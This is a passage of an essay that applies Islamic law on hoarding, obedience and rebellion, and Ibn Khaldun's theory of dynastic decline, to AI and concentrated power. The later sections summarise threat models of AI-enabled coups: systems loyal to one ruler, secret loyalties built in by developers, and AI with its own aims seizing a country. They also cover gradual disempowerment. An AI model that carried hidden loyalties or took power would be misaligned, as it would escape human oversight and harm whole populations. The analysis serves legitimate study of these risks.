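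But al-Marghinani's argument depends on what would have grown otherwise. If the farmer had left his field empty, his neighbours would have lost nothing. If he had bought most of the valley's seed during a shortage, however, they could otherwise have sown it themselves, and he could no longer claim that he had left them no worse off. A laboratory that trains its model on a large share of the world's scarce chips is in a similar position. The exemption for one's own product is therefore weaker for the largest laboratories than for small ones. This goes beyond anything al-Marghinani wrote, and it wouldn't by itself make the model hoarded goods, but it is a reason to look at how the company got its chips.

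Necessity can also override the exemption. Kamali writes that the law can force a sale at a fair price in some cases, including when someone owns surplus food while others starve, and he doesn't limit this to food that the owner bought. Suppose a company's private model could design a treatment during a deadly epidemic, and no other model was nearly as capable. A government could then order the company to run the model for public health agencies and pay it the usual price for such work. The company would keep the model.

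Kamali gives weapons in wartime as another example, since their owners can't put off selling until the enemy wins. The Pentagon could have used this argument against Anthropic when it threatened to force the company to supply Claude without limits. But the rule requires an owner to sell the weapons he has, and doesn't clearly require him to make a different kind. Anthropic had offered to sell Claude with two limits it wouldn't remove.

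Under these texts, the company is free to keep its model unless there is such an emergency. Someone who thinks this gives the company too much power will find more support in the rules about effective control than in the ban on hoarding.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

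Anthropic had made the model itself, and its stated purpose was to prevent harm, so two of the four conditions for hoarding are not met. If the company was telling the truth, no school would call this hoarding. Joseph's grain store is a better comparison, because he also kept something back for the public's good, and people had to believe him when he said that a famine was coming.

Outsiders could check part of what Anthropic said. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them. The jump in exploitation supports the restriction, because an attacker needs to exploit a flaw, while a defender can repair it once someone has found it. If rivals kept to the trend, defenders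 had about seven months before models with this ability became common.

The restriction was also short, which counts in Anthropic's favour. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A hoarder waits for the price to rise, whereas Anthropic seems to have waited until it could sell such a model more safely. These motives can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a company also gains from a reputation for having something too powerful to sell. Unlike Joseph, who answered to the king who had put him in charge of the grain, Anthropic decided for itself how dangerous its model was and when the danger had passed.

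The weaker part of the arrangement was the choice of who got the model early. A large bank on the list could repair its software in May, while a small hospital that wasn't on it had to wait, even though its software might have had the same flaws. Anthropic couldn't have served everyone without giving the model to attackers too, and one seller choosing its customers isn't the pact between merchants that Ibn Taymiyya condemned. But the hospital needed protection as much as the bank did, so by analogy with the townspeople's claim in al-Kasani, Anthropic owed the hospital some explanation of how it chose, and perhaps a way to apply.

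A government might want to make such restrictions permanent by licensing only two or three companies to sell models with strong hacking skills. It could have good reasons, but it would also create the closed market that worried Ibn Taymiyya. By his rule, the government would then have to make those companies charge the hospital a fair price.

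## Obedience to unjust rulers and its limits

Most Sunni jurists held that subjects should refuse a ruler's unlawful orders but not revolt, even if he ignored his advisers, sold monopolies to his friends and dismissed any judge who ruled against him. They based this on sayings of the Prophet, some of which seem to conflict, and on their judgment of how much harm revolts do.

### Obey, refuse, but don't fight

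The two hadith collections Sunnis trust most, those of Muslim and al-Bukhari, contain strong commands to obey rulers. In *Sahih Muslim 1836*, the Prophet tells believers to obey a ruler in good times and bad, even when he unfairly favors someone else over them. *Sahih Muslim 1846 b* adds that rulers and subjects will each bear the burden of their own actions. Another hadith commands obedience even to a ruler who beats believers' backs and takes their wealth.

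In *Sahih Muslim 1840a*, the Prophet limits obedience by saying that nobody should obey an order to disobey God. He had sent out a force under a commander, who lit a fire and ordered his men to walk into it. Some were about to obey, but others objected that they had become Muslims to escape hellfire. The Prophet told the first group that if they had gone in, they would have stayed there until the Day of Judgment. *Reconceptualizing Political Obedience in Islamic Thought* (Bakour, 2025) gives a version in which the commander had a sense of humour and was testing his men. In both versions, the men who refused didn't attack him.

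Other hadith limit when subjects may fight a ruler. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 7055, 7056*, a companion recalls pledging not to fight the ruler except in a case of open unbelief. In *Sahih Muslim 1854 b*, people ask whether they should fight bad rulers, and the Prophet says no, as long as the rulers pray. Some readers take "pray" literally, while others think it stands for a ruler's commitment to the faith as a whole, which would let subjects fight many more rulers.

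Subjects can obey an unjust ruler and still speak against him. According to the chapter heading above *Sahih Muslim 1854 c*, denouncing rulers is a duty when they break God's law, and the pledge of obedience in *Sahih al-Bukhari 7199, 7200* includes a promise to speak the truth without fear of blame.

Bakour reports that a subject may also resist an unlawful seizure of her property, even by the ruler, and that she dies a martyr if he kills her for it. Bakour distinguishes this from trying to overthrow the government. A farmer who bars her door against the governor's soldiers is therefore not rebelling, but the governor will probably call it a rebellion if forty of her neighbours do the same at once.

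### After the civil wars

Within thirty years of the Prophet's death, Muslims were fighting each other. His widow Aisha and two senior companions went to war against Ali in 656. Mu'awiya fought Ali next, and a Kharijite killed Ali in 661. In 680 the army of Mu'awiya's son Yazid killed Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, and a second civil war lasted until 692. The Arabic word for such strife is *fitna*, which originally meant melting gold or silver to purify it. Bakour found that in the chapters on fitna in five hadith collections, the word mostly means Muslims fighting Muslims.

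On Gibb's account, these wars and the Kharijite revolts pushed jurists from one extreme, demanding a just caliph, to the other, accepting anyone with an army. In *Rebellion and Violence in Islamic Law*, Abou El Fadl quotes the passages that scholars usually cite for this shift. Al-Ghazali wrote that people must obey even a barbarous sultan if he has military support and deposing him would cause unendurable strife. He reasoned that if the sultan's rule were void, his appointments of judges would be void too, and nobody could legally marry.

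Ibn Jama'a went further, writing that if one man takes power by force and another then defeats him, the second becomes the ruler, for the sake of the Muslims' welfare and unity. Under this rule, subjects should oppose a rebel but obey him as soon as he wins.

Abou El Fadl concludes that if a jurist accepts a usurper only because of his power, the usurper has no moral claim against the next challenger. So Ibn Jama'a's rule requires subjects to accept whoever wins a fight, but it does little to make the present ruler legitimate.

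Abou El Fadl also rejects the idea that jurists gave up on justice. In his view, they behaved like lawyers, who generally prefer order, and attached many exceptions to the rule that people must obey those in power. They also couldn't call every rebel a sinner for theological reasons. Sunnis respect all the Prophet's companions, and this would have condemned Aisha, who had rebelled.

Ibn Taymiyya had a similar problem. According to Jaan Islam, he forbade revolt even against Yazid, whom he considered unjust, but he couldn't accept that Husayn had deserved to die. He therefore argued that Husayn had not really contested Yazid's rule. That argument was harder to apply to Ibn al-Zubayr, who set up a rival caliphate after Husayn's death, and Ibn Taymiyya mostly avoided discussing him.

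### Those who were willing to fight

The Zaydis, like the Kharijites, accepted revolt, and they expected a rightful imam to take up arms. The Mu'tazilis, theologians who gave reason a large role, made commanding right and forbidding wrong one of their five principles. Many of them held that this duty could require force against an unjust ruler, if the rebels could win.

Some early Sunnis agreed. Abu Hanifa, whose followers founded the Hanafi school, held that people should first warn a corrupt ruler and may use force if warnings fail. Bakour reports that he encouraged revolts against the Umayyad caliphs in 740 and the Abbasids about twenty years later, both of which failed.

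The later Hanafi al-Jassas (d. 981) attacked scholars who condemned armed resistance as fitna and held the sultan beyond reproach even when he killed innocent people. He blamed their attitude for the rise of ungodly men, the spread of injustice and the loss of fortified border towns. His argument is a good reply to anyone who treats patience with unjust rulers as the safe choice.

### Sixty years against one night

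In his treatise on government, Ibn Taymiyya quotes a saying that sixty years under an unjust ruler are better than one night without a ruler. He adds that experience shows this to be true, according to The Humble I (2022), a Muslim website. The saying was already old, and there are many like it. The companion Ibn Mas'ud preferred fifty years of injustice to one month of killing and lying. In the version Gibb quotes, sixty years of tyranny are better than an hour of civil strife.

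These can't be measurements. Sixty years contain about 21,900 nights, but fifty years contain only 600 months, so Ibn Mas'ud's version makes disorder far less terrible than Ibn Taymiyya's does. Still, there is a serious argument behind them. A revolt kills people whether or not it succeeds. It ends the ruler's injustice only if it succeeds, and his successor may be no better. So a revolt makes sense only if

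*chance of success × harm that a better ruler would prevent > harm done by the fighting*

Suppose an unjust ruler has twenty years left, and a better one would save 500 lives a year. Replacing him would save 10,000 lives, so a revolt with a one-in-five chance of success would save 2,000 on average. If the fighting would kill 15,000 people, the jurists were right to forbid the revolt.

Some historical evidence supports pessimism about revolt. The theologian al-Ash'ari (d. 936) documented many revolts in the first two centuries of Islam by men descended from the Prophet's family. Ibn Khaldun wrote about pious reformers who rose against emirs without a strong enough group behind them and died along with their followers. But the Abbasids took power by revolt in 750. Because people remember a successful revolt as the founding of a dynasty, the record of revolts looks worse than it is.

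The saying also compares an unjust ruler with no ruler at all, though a revolt may quickly produce a new ruler. And adding up lives ignores whose lives they are. If a ruler persecutes one minority, the majority can recommend patience while suffering little itself.

Ibn Taymiyya didn't apply this weighing to every ruler. Jaan Islam explains that Ibn Taymiyya accepted flawed Muslim kings but supported fighting the Mongols because they had abandoned Islam's law. Sadat's killers later drew on this argument, which shows that the limits of obedience depend heavily on who decides that a ruler has gone too far.

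### How a caliph could lose his office

In principle, a caliph could lose his office without a revolt. Al-Mawardi's *Ordinances of Government* gives two main grounds, loss of moral character and loss of physical capacity. The first covers a caliph who gives in to his desires and openly does what God forbids. Jurists disagreed about one who adopts an unorthodox belief through misinterpretation. The second covers permanent insanity, blindness and the loss of both hands or both feet.

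A caliph can also lose his freedom to act. If an enemy captures him and there is no hope of rescue, the community may choose someone else. If one of his own aides takes control, the caliph keeps his office, and the aide's decisions stand as long as they are just and lawful. If they aren't, the caliph should look for someone to free him. Al-Mawardi served caliphs who were in much this position.

Al-Mawardi names no court to judge whether a caliph has sinned badly enough to lose office, which is harder to establish than whether he has gone blind. His rule about the aide may be more useful today. By inference, a president who signs whatever an AI system recommends is in a similar position to a caliph controlled by his aide. He would keep his title, but others should check whether the system's decisions are lawful, and he should be able to free himself from its control.

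### Rebels with a cause and a following

Once a revolt had begun, jurists applied a separate law of rebellion, or *baghy*. According to an article from the ELCA, an American Lutheran church, someone counts as a rebel only if they have a reason for revolting, based on some interpretation of the law, and wide support or power. Anyone who lacks either is a common criminal. A large gang that robs travellers fails the first condition, and a lone man who kills a tax collector over a point of theology fails the second.

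Rebels who met both conditions had considerable protection. *brief princeton student discusses islamic law* (1991), from the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian, reports a talk in which Abou El Fadl explained the rules. He said a government can't prosecute people who only contemplate rebellion, and should use force against actual rebels only after everything else has failed. It may not confiscate captured rebels' property or punish them for long periods. In a later essay, he writes that many jurists also wanted the government to leave groups like the Kharijites alone, even while they preached openly, until they took up arms and clearly intended to rebel.

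Jurists who forbade revolt still protected rebels, partly because they had to account for Aisha's war against Ali. Ali reportedly called his opponents "our brothers who rebelled against us". Mild treatment also gives rebels a reason to surrender.

Because a group needs a following to count as rebels, the law treats 20,000 rebels better than twenty people with the same cause. AI could make this much worse by letting a government read everyone's messages and arrest the first twenty before they find any supporters (an inference). They would never have enough of a following to count as rebels, so the government could treat them all as criminals. The ban on prosecuting people for plans they haven't acted on therefore matters more than the protections for captured rebels.

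### The uprisings of 2011

When people rose up against Arab governments in 2010 and 2011, scholars had to apply these rules. Bakour describes some who backed the protesters and criticised their governments, others who told people to obey, often with the state's support, and a third group who kept quiet. In Syria, al-Buti opposed the uprising and died in an explosion at his mosque in 2013.

Al-Raysuni, who also defends binding consultation, supported the protesters. He argued that the real fitna came from governments that killed, kidnapped and tortured people. He cited a Hanafi text under which people who revolt because the ruler has wronged them are not legally rebels. Under the same text, the ruler must stop wronging them, and everyone else should help neither side.

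Rashid al-Ghannushi, a leading Tunisian Islamist, wanted to know several things before anyone took up arms, including whether people had lost confidence in the ruler, what they would sacrifice, which tribes, parties and unions would join, and whether foreign armies would step in to save the government. He also listed nonviolent actions, such as strikes, boycotts and refusing to pay taxes.

Bakour argues that obedience is conditional. In his reading of Qur'an 4:58–59, those in authority are people who fulfil trusts, judge fairly and refer disputes to God and the Messenger. He thinks most current rulers in the region fail this test, so people owe them only an emergency kind of obedience, like that owed to a man with a gun. He also notes that hadith compilers placed the sayings on obedience near others on rulers' duties and on speaking the truth to rulers.

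His conclusion is more cautious than this suggests. He says people should put up with the existing government, even though it is repugnant, if a revolt might destroy public order. But he also cites jurists who thought revolt was a duty when it was certain to succeed. Such certainty is rare, so in practice his position is close to the one most Sunni jurists already held.

Events since 2011 support both sides of the argument. Tunisians drove out their ruler within a month, with a few hundred deaths, though a later president took back much of the power they had won. By some estimates, the war in Syria killed more than half a million people. But waiting for the tyrant to die had not worked there either, because the Assad family had ruled since 1970 and passed power from father to son. The regime finally fell in December 2024, after an armed offensive that lasted less than two weeks.

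### A tyranny that doesn't die with the tyrant

The old argument for patience depends partly on rulers dying, and a subject could expect one to last about sixty years at most. If AI helped a ruling family or party keep control for a century, the argument would be weaker. No classical jurist considered this, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

Take the same ruler as before, but suppose AI would let his system outlast him and do the same harm for 100 years. Replacing the system would save 50,000 lives instead of 10,000, so patience would be five times as harmful. But the same AI would help the police find conspirators. If it cut the chance of a successful revolt from one in five to one in fifty, attempting a revolt would save only 1,000 lives on average, half as many as before, even though the regime is much worse.

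Jurists made ability a condition of any duty to revolt, so subjects who were unable to revolt would have to be patient indefinitely. A tyrant's claim to their patience would therefore grow stronger as he entrenched himself.

The reasoning that forbids revolt also favours putting checks on power before anyone is entrenched. Suppose that, before a surveillance system is in place, a law requires a judge whom the ruler can't dismiss to approve each use of it. If that law has even a one in ten chance of preventing the century of tyranny, it saves 5,000 lives on average, without a war. Abou El Fadl gives a different reason for such checks, arguing that a political system with no means of holding the unjust to account is already unjust, even if nobody in it has yet done wrong.

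The same calculation can also justify an early revolt. If rebels had a two-in-five chance of success before the cameras went up, they would save 20,000 lives on average, more than the 15,000 lost in the fighting. People who believe that time is running out will be tempted to think their chances are that good. Checks are much safer because, if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated, the country has only appointed a judge it didn't need, while a revolt would have killed 15,000 people.

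It isn't yet clear whether AI makes autocracies last. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The ChatGPT user's request for a tool to track Uyghurs suggests that officials want newer AI for similar purposes. Neither shows how long a government will survive. Rulers do still fall, as in October 2025, when Madagascar's president fled after an army unit sided with protesters. But Madagascar isn't known for its AI, so his fall is weak evidence about states that depend on it.

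Better evidence will take a long time to gather, because many autocracies lasted for decades without AI. A country that waits for proof may get it only after its government has become impossible to remove.

### Soldiers, officials and engineers

The unit in Madagascar had urged other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot protesters. On the main Sunni view, soldiers are right to refuse such orders, but that view would not have allowed the unit's colonel to take over the country, as he then did. Ibn Jama'a would still have told everyone to obey the colonel once he had taken power.

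Refusing an order to do wrong is a different kind of duty from revolt. In the story of the fire, the men didn't have to show that refusing would do more good than harm. Most jurists also held that even a threat of death, let alone a superior's order, doesn't excuse killing an innocent person.

By inference, the duty also covers the people who build and run AI for a government. Suppose an interior minister tells an engineer to make a message-scanning system list everyone who attended a dissident's funeral, so that the police can arrest them. She must refuse, and she may tell the minister why. If he tells her to use a clumsy new form for recording searches, she must obey, because the order is only annoying. Secretly wrecking the system is closer to revolt, and she would have to consider what else might fail.

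Many orders are harder to judge than these. "Better crowd analysis" could help prevent a crush at a stadium or help find protesters. The soldiers at the fire argued among themselves and took the question to the Prophet. An engineer also needs someone to ask, preferably a judge outside the ministry who can answer within days and protect her job in the meantime.

Refusal also depends on the ruler needing the people who refuse, and rulers may need them less as AI takes over their work. Refusal is therefore most effective early. If a ministry needs forty engineers to build a surveillance system and thirty refuse, the project may stop. Once the system is running, a single operator who refuses will probably just lose her job.

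## Ibn Khaldun on how ruling groups decline, and whether AI changes it

An operator's refusal matters only if the ruler needs operators. Ibn Khaldun studied what rulers need other people for, and he had seen it firsthand. Leezenberg's *Ibn Khaldûn, the Muqaddima* (2024) recounts that the ruler of Fez imprisoned him in 1357 on suspicion of treason. Nine years later, Ibn Khaldun surrendered the town of Bougie to rebels who had killed its king, and then had to flee.

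In the *Muqaddima*, Ibn Khaldun argued that a ruler gradually replaces the people who brought him to power with people he pays, and that this eventually destroys his dynasty. AI could change this pattern if it let a ruler rule without either group.

### From the desert to the palace

The cycle begins with *asabiyya*, the solidarity that makes members of a group willing to fight and die for each other. Franz Rosenthal translates it as "group feeling" in the abridged edition of Ibn Khaldun's *The Muqaddimah* (2015). This solidarity usually comes from kinship, but growing up together or long friendship can also produce it. Ibn Khaldun thought it was strongest among desert tribes, who own little and have to defend themselves.

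Suppose such a tribe conquers a rich city. At first the chief shares the revenue and the glory with his kinsmen, because he can't hold the city without them. Once he feels secure, he wants to rule alone. His cousins have as good a claim to the throne as he does, so he shuts them out of office and kills the most dangerous of them.

The ruler now needs protection from his own family, so he hires outsiders as soldiers, ministers and tax collectors. They are less devoted to him than his kinsmen were, and they cost more. Everyone at court gets used to palaces and fine clothes, and soldiers' pay has to rise to match. Because revenue grows more slowly than pay, he can afford fewer soldiers with each raise. He increases taxes, invents new duties on trade and finally seizes people's property. Farmers and merchants stop working, which reduces his revenue further.

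The outlying provinces usually break away first. Then a new group, as poor and united as the chief's tribe once was, attacks the centre. Ibn Khaldun expected the newcomers to win by wearing the old dynasty down over years, since people are slow to abandon a family they have always obeyed.

Hired men can also take over from inside, most often when a child inherits the throne. His vizier encourages him to enjoy himself and leave the army and the treasury to others. The vizier governs in the child's name but avoids royal titles, which would provoke the ruling family. Ibn Khaldun thought rulers rarely regained control after this.

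### Three generations of forty years

Ibn Khaldun thought a dynasty lasts about three generations. The first keeps the toughness of desert life. The second grows up in comfort but has known the founders and remembers some of their virtues. The third has forgotten those virtues and needs others to defend it. He counted a generation as forty years, the time a person takes to mature, and supported this with the forty years the Israelites spent in the desert while a generation used to humiliation died out. Three generations make 120 years, which the physicians and astrologers of his day considered the natural human lifespan.

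Ibn Khaldun wrote that dynasties last 120 years "as a rule", give or take a few years, and that a worn-out dynasty can survive longer if nobody attacks it. He knew that the Abbasids had lasted more than four times as long, from 750 until the Mongols ended their rule in Baghdad in 1258. He explained that large dynasties last longer because they lose their many provinces one at a time. He also thought that after several generations people obey a ruling family almost as an article of faith, so it can manage with hired soldiers and very little asabiyya.

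The figure of 120 years allows so many exceptions that it is nearly impossible to disprove. Ibn Khaldun's account of why dynasties weaken is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the number.

### A thousand ruined villages

In a story that Ibn Khaldun took from the historian al-Mas'udi, a Persian king hears an owl and asks his chief priest what it is saying. The priest answers that a female owl will marry her suitor only if he gives her twenty ruined villages to hoot in. The suitor has promised her a thousand if the king continues to rule. The king had been taking farms from the people who worked them and giving the land to courtiers, who neglected it and paid no tax. He gives the farms back, and his treasury and army recover.

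Ibn Khaldun believed that people work and invest because they expect to keep what they earn. For example, in a province with 1,000 farms that each grow 100 sacks of grain, a 10% tax brings in 10,000 sacks. If the ruler raises the tax to 40%, half the farmers may leave and the rest may grow only 40 sacks each, which would bring in only 8,000 sacks. Rulers usually respond to such a shortfall by adding another tax.

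He also warned rulers against going into business. A ruler who trades can force farmers to sell to him cheaply and merchants to buy from him at high prices, until they give up their work and stop paying taxes. By inference, his warning also applies to governments that own AI companies and set the rules for their competitors.

He noted that only people whom nobody can punish can commit this kind of injustice. The religious law therefore contains repeated threats against it, intended to make them restrain themselves. Falling revenue is a more practical restraint, but it works slowly. In a large city, the damage may not become visible until another dynasty has replaced the one that caused it.

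### Equations for solidarity

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, turned asabiyya into a quantity that rises and falls. *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires* (2015) builds on his equations, which follow a state's size, A, and its average solidarity, S, on a scale from 0 to 1:

*change in A = c × A × S × (1 − A/h) − a*

*change in S = r × (1 − A/2b) × S × (1 − S)*

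The constants c and r set the speed of change, h is the distance over which the state can project its power, a is the pressure from its neighbours, and b is the width of the frontier zone. Turchin thought solidarity grows in the frontier zone, because people there face a common enemy, and decays in the safe interior.

In the second equation, solidarity rises while A is less than 2b and falls when A is greater. If the frontier zone is 100 kilometres wide, solidarity starts to fall once the state extends more than 200 kilometres. The state keeps growing for a while on the solidarity it has left, then becomes too weak to hold off its neighbours and shrinks.

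Turchin also let many such states interact on a map. *Spiral orbits* examines whether a state needs neighbours to rise and fall repeatedly. It adds a second kind of solidarity, "metaasabiya", which can develop after the first, as a religion might. With both kinds, a single state can go through several rises and falls. Ibn Khaldun similarly thought religion gave a group extra strength, and cited the battle of al-Qadisiyya, where by his figures some 30,000 Muslims beat 120,000 Persians.

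The models show that his idea is coherent, but not that real dynasties fell for this reason. Turchin also replaced luxury with distance from the frontier as the main cause of decay. And a model can produce dynastic cycles without asabiyya. *Generalized models as a universal approach* describes one for China with only farmers, bandits and rulers, in which dynasties may rise and fall or remain stable.

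### Slave soldiers and short reigns

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) provides evidence about the hired soldiers themselves. Blaydes and Chaney compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and in the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings then increasingly outlasted Muslim sultans. In a 2011 version of the study, they also looked for the date when European rule became more stable, and found that it coincided with the emergence of feudal institutions.

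They think this is because of who did the fighting. After the fall of Rome, European kings were too poor to hire armies and relied on landed nobles. In a passage Blattman quotes, they explain that these nobles could restrain a king who abused his power. Sultans inherited better bureaucracies and used *mamluks*, slave soldiers imported from outside the Muslim world.

A mamluk had no family or land of his own to protect him, so he depended entirely on his master. *Comparing Medieval Europe & The Middle East*, a class reading, calls him a "superb instrument of his master's will" as long as he obeyed, but adds that his disobedience was all the more disastrous. Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves*, which summarises a book by the historian Daniel Pipes, describes how such soldiers often rose to leading positions in government.

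In Egypt, the Mamluk soldiers took the throne. About fifty sultans ruled in the 267 years of the Mamluk sultanate, or roughly one every five years. England had thirteen kings in the same period. Egypt is an extreme case, but it fits the general finding that kings who had to bargain with their barons seem to have been safer than sultans whose soldiers had no independent standing.

The study can't prove that slave soldiers caused the difference, because European kings increasingly left the crown to their eldest sons, which gave rivals less to fight over. Reign length is also a poor measure of how long a system lasts. Mamluk sultans fell often, but the Mamluk system lasted more than twice as long as Ibn Khaldun's 120 years.

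Ibn Khaldun lived in Cairo under the Mamluk sultanate and noticed that it was strong partly because the sultans kept buying new boys who were used to hardship. The sons of mamluks grew up in comfort and made poor soldiers. He thought bringing in new recruits this way might cure a dynasty's old age for a time.

### Ruling without soldiers

Ibn Khaldun wrote that royal authority has two foundations, in a passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reproduces. The first is might and group feeling, which takes the form of soldiers, and the second is the money that supports those soldiers. Two arguments from 2025 suggest that AI could give a ruler each foundation without the people who used to supply it.

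In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) discuss whether AI could replace the soldiers and others a coup depends on. Seizing a country has always required other people's help. A general who wants to overthrow the government needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to carry them out and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a few people might be able to seize power.

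They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys only him. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would remain after the army bought them. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. The last route might not need robots if the systems could turn the army's existing weapons against it.

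A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that anyone who tries this has to trust AI to seize power for him, and can't easily use people to control it while it does so. If the AI has aims of its own, it could keep the country for itself. By inference, it might be more dangerous than the child king's vizier, who was one man with jealous rivals, because thousands of copies of one model might cooperate better than any tribe.

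### Ruling without taxpayers

Money is the other foundation, and it could be lost more slowly and without a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply because governments and companies need their work. People rarely notice the second kind of influence because they have never been without it. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

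If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Income will then go to whoever owns the AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues add that even cruel societies of the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they still ran on human labour. In the opinion column *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy?*, Al-Bari argues more generally that democracy depends on who has material power, and asks whether AI is changing that.

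The farmers in Ibn Khaldun's province could punish an unjust ruler by leaving. A state that raises $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and purchases, would lose about $45 billion if it drove half of those people out of work or out of the country. If $90 billion came from five AI companies and only $10 billion from everyone else, the same injustice would cost the state about $5 billion, and its ruler might not notice the ruin he had caused.

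Oil monarchies are a partial precedent. Some tax their citizens very little and give them little say in government. Many also pay them generously, so people can live well under a ruler who doesn't need their taxes, though he could decide to stop paying them.

Critics have attacked this argument from two sides. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures have had to keep people productive and that this limit would disappear. But it argues that a slow loss of influence is much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power, and that the slow route still requires AI to be misaligned. Whether it does depends on what the AI is aligned with. A system that faithfully serves one ruler is aligned with him but can still free him from needing taxpayers.

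The other criticism is that the argument leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, as if societies would not organise against a slide towards disaster. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke major conflict before the technology arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

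Ibn Khaldun would probably have agreed that people fight over power long before they quietly lose it. But he thought resistance needed a strong group behind it, which the pious reformers he described had lacked. Strikes are one of the main ways ordinary people can exert pressure, and they lose their force once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years.

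### The hired army that never grows soft

Ijtihad's *Why Ibn Khaldun Still Matters* connects Ibn Khaldun with the age of AI, but it uses asabiyya to describe digital connectivity as a new source of solidarity. Applying Ibn Khaldun's account of hired soldiers to AI is an inference.

On one reading, AI would give Ibn Khaldun's rulers what they wanted from a hired army. It has no family claim to the throne and doesn't need to be kept in luxury. Rulers also wouldn't have to keep buying replacements because their soldiers' sons had grown up in comfort. But AI would stop the cycle entirely only if it removed every cause of decline.

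| Cause of decline | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Hired soldiers turn on the ruler | The systems obey him, and nobody can secretly change this |
| Pay and luxury outgrow revenue | The systems cost less than the people they replace |
| Injustice ruins the taxpayers | AI brings in enough money without them |
| Soft heirs lose control | The systems govern well for a weak heir and never take his place |
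| A tougher group attacks | No rival, at home or abroad, has AI that can defeat his |

Cost is probably the easiest of these conditions to meet. The last may be the hardest, because a ruler can't control what other countries build. He can keep buying better systems to match theirs, and so still depend on whoever makes them, or he can stop and let his army become obsolete, which is much like growing soft.

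Authority may also involve more than force. Balássy and Sziládi (2026), in *Ibn Khaldun and the Cyclical Structure of Power*, argue that Ibn Khaldun didn't see it merely as formal rule, command or coercion. A ruler with a perfect machine army could make people obey without making them loyal. Their lack of loyalty would be a serious weakness if he ever needed their help, but under the conditions in the table he never would.

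### The engineers as the next tribe

On the other reading, the ruler still depends on people, but different ones. Somebody has to make the chips, keep the power stations running, update the models and find out why drones fail. By inference, they would be in the position of the mamluks, close to the source of power and hard to replace.

A ruler who pays 100,000 soldiers and police $20,000 a year each spends $2 billion on wages. If he replaced them with machines that 300 technicians look after, he could pay each technician $1 million a year and spend only $300 million on wages. He could also watch 300 people much more closely than 100,000. But a disloyal technician could do him much more harm than a deserter from the old force, because one technician with the right password might disable a tenth of the machines.

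The technicians could become the next ruling group only under three conditions. The ruler must be unable to replace them quickly, either with other people or with AI that does their work. They must be able to stop or redirect the systems before he can have them arrested. They must also trust each other enough to act together, and Ibn Khaldun's theory is most relevant to this last condition.

Well-paid strangers on short contracts have very little asabiyya. If one of them suggests a plot, the others are safest reporting it. Ibn Khaldun thought followers who joined a leader before he had power were bound to him almost like relatives, while those who came later were closer to servants. So a company's first twenty engineers, who worked nights together before anyone had heard of it, would be more capable of a coup than the next 2,000. He would also expect the leader to push them out for that reason.

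Foreign suppliers don't need this kind of solidarity. A government that buys its chips and models from another country depends on that country's laws and companies, and one decision there could stop its updates. That would give the supplier's government power over the ruler without conquest.

The second reading fits better while AI still depends on people in many workplaces and countries to build and supply it. The first becomes more plausible as AI takes over its own research, chip-making and repair. A country could go through this change without any obvious turning point, since replacing each technician with a machine makes only a small difference.

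Neither reading is very reassuring for people outside the ruling group. In 1250 the mamluks of a dead Egyptian sultan murdered his son and took over the country. The peasants had new rulers, but those rulers still needed them to grow grain. A group that ruled through AI might not need other people's labor.
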